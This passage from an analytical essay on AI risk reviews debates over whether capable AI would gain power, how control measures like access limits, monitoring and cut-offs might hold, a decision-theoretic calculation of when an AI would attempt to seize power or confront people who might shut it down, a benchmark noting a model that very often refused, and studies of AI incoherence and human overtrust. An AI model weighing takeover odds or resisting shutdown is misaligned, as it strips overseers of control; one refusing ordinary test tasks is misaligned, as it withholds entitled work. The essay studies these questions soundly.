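In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will probably become more capable. They argue that the danger depends on power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors, but technology lets them alter the planet's climate. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another such technology and deny that it is, in any useful sense, more intelligent than people who use it.

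On this view, people can let AI become very capable while preventing it from becoming powerful. They can give each system only the access its task requires, monitor what it does, and install automatic cut-offs like those that halt trading when a stock market crashes. People can use these safeguards without knowing how far ahead the AI can predict.

Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman also argue that people with AI tools could compete with a superintelligence. As AI Impacts describes their view, detailed prediction helps with short-term goals, while long-term goals depend on rules of thumb that need less intelligence. They cite Swedish data showing that doctors, lawyers and economists have higher cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. AI Impacts replies that finding good rules of thumb also takes skill, and that the Swedish figures could mean chief executives need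 other qualities too, such as charisma. AI Impacts concludes that the gap between people and AI may be smaller than one might expect, but probably isn't close to zero.

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* is a longer reply to Narayanan and Kapoor from a group that expects AI to improve itself rapidly. It concedes that some error is irreducible, and even that there may not be much room for improvement in forecasting. But it argues that there is no reason for the limit to be at the human level, because evolution didn't select people for accurate forecasting. So some of the people most worried about an AI takeover accept that AI might never be much better than humans at forecasting.

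The AI Futures Project supports the kind of controls Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, but only while AI is close to human ability. It compares a hostile superintelligence to a national spy agency, which ordinary passwords and spam filters won't keep out. The CIA presumably has excellent computer security, but it still has to worry about whether its employees are Russian spies. The group argues that developers will similarly have to make sure the AI doesn't want to harm people.

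They also disagree about how AI would gain access to important decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to test a system on minor tasks first. In their example, if a robot told to buy paperclips quickly ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down long before it ran anything important. The AI Futures Project answers that the boldest users determine how fast AI is adopted. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and says this happened mostly without any decision by hospitals. The figure is evidence that people adopt AI quickly and informally, but it doesn't show that they are losing control of it.

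The idea that people share in AI's abilities has a weakness that Narayanan and Kapoor partly acknowledge. They say that a chess player working with a program can hardly do better than follow its advice. If the same became true in medicine or military planning, people would benefit from the AI's abilities only as long as its advice was honest.

Organisations' slow adoption of AI offers even less protection against deliberate misuse. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that attackers don't have to wait for them to adopt it. They think the risk depends on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well society prepares. They also say adversaries can match the leading AI systems within months. This supports Lee's expectation that no AI will stay far ahead for long, but it also means dangerous abilities will spread.

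### Would uncertainty deter an AI?

An AI that was not omniscient could rarely be sure that an attempt to seize power would succeed, and if it knew this, it might not try. Suppose an AI expects to get 10 units of whatever it values if it cooperates with people, 1,000 if it seizes power, and nothing if it tries and fails. If it cares only about the average result, it will try whenever it thinks its chance of success is above 1% (10 / 1,000).

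A more cautious AI might value each extra unit less than the last. If its satisfaction grows with the square root of what it gets, it would need at least a 10% chance of success, because √10 / √1,000 = 0.1. People could also deter it by making cooperation more attractive. If the AI were guaranteed 500 units for cooperating, even the AI that cares only about averages would need a 50% chance.

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) studies a similar choice for an AI that people might shut down and whose goals conflict with theirs. If confrontation brings only a finite loss, an AI that cares enough about the distant future will choose it, unless people find a way to change its incentives. This result comes from a simplified model and doesn't show that real AI systems would have such goals.

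*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) tested how existing models gamble by offering them a choice between a sure number of tokens and a 50% chance of 20 tokens. An AI that cared only about the average payoff would be indifferent when the sure amount was about 10. GPT-4.1 would accept about 7.6 tokens instead of the gamble, which is cautious. GPT-5.6 would accept about 9.5, which counts as neutral on this test.

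Newer models were generally closer to neutral, apparently because they more often calculate the average result of each option and choose the option with the higher average. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was more cautious, and Opus 5.5 was so cautious that it very often refused. Caution therefore doesn't always disappear as models become more capable, and developers may be able to influence it.

Mikaelson and colleagues warn that choices between lotteries may not predict what a model would do in a real situation. They tested only even odds, whereas an attempt to seize power might offer a small chance of an enormous gain. The results are a reason not to assume uncertainty would deter an AI, but they are weak evidence about whether it would take such a gamble.

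An AI could also overestimate its chances, try too early and fail, which would warn everyone else. In that respect, people might be safer with an AI that makes mistakes, although a failed attempt could still do terrible damage.

### Accidents and misplaced trust

An AI's mistakes could cause a catastrophe. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked whether very capable systems will fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by acting incoherently. To measure this, they divided models' errors into bias, which is the same every time, and variance, which changes from one attempt to the next.

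Suppose the correct setting for a valve at a chemical plant is 50. If an AI always sets it to 60, the error is all bias, whereas if the AI chooses 40 or 60 at random, the error is all variance. The average squared error is 100 in both cases, but only the AI that always chooses 60 behaves as if it had the wrong goal.

Hägele and colleagues measured incoherence as the share of a model's error due to variance, and found that it changed with model size, but not in the same way in every experiment. They conclude that making models larger probably won't eliminate incoherence on its own. They think this suggests a future in which AI sometimes causes industrial accidents but is less likely to pursue a harmful goal consistently. The experiments tested existing models, so the conclusion about far more capable ones is an extrapolation. An erratic AI would struggle to carry out a long secret plan, but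 it could still cause a blackout if it ran a power grid.

An AI is more dangerous if people trust it too much to check its work. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, tested how people behave when they think an AI has predicted their choice. The experiment had 1,305 participants and several versions, most of which were based on a puzzle called Newcomb's paradox. Box A holds $1. Box B holds $3 if an AI has predicted that the participant will take only box B, and nothing if it has predicted both. The prediction is already final, so taking both boxes pays $1 more than taking box B alone, whatever the AI predicted.

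In the first two studies, 41% to 45% of participants who thought an AI had made a prediction took only box B. When they thought a random device had filled the box, 15% to 26% did the same. So some people would have given up the dollar anyway, but mentioning AI raised the share by about 15 to 30 percentage points, even though no AI had predicted anything.

Taking only box B is the better choice only if the AI is right more than two-thirds of the time, even for people who treat that choice as a sign that the money is there. Participants in the second study put the AI's accuracy at about 62% on average. At that accuracy, the expected payoff is 0.62 × $3 = $1.86 for taking only box B and 0.38 × $3 + $1 = $2.14 for taking both. So many participants seem to have given the AI more weight than their own estimates of its accuracy justified.

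Experience only partly corrected this. In one version with five rounds, the supposed AI always predicted that people would take both boxes, so box B was empty every time. In the last round, 31% of participants still chose only box B. Across this version and another in which the prediction was always "only box B", the share of correct predictions rose from 51% to 59% because people changed their behaviour while the predictions stayed the same. Someone looking only at the scores might have concluded that the AI was getting better at predicting people.

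The experiments show that belief in an AI's foresight can change what people do, even when the AI has no foresight. They are weaker evidence that people would obey a dangerous AI, because the stakes were a few dollars and the supposed AI gave no advice. People also defer to human experts in this way. When Naito and Shirado described imaginary situations such as a job interview, 37% of choices followed the same pattern when a human expert had made the prediction, 27% when an AI had, and 11% when there was no prediction.
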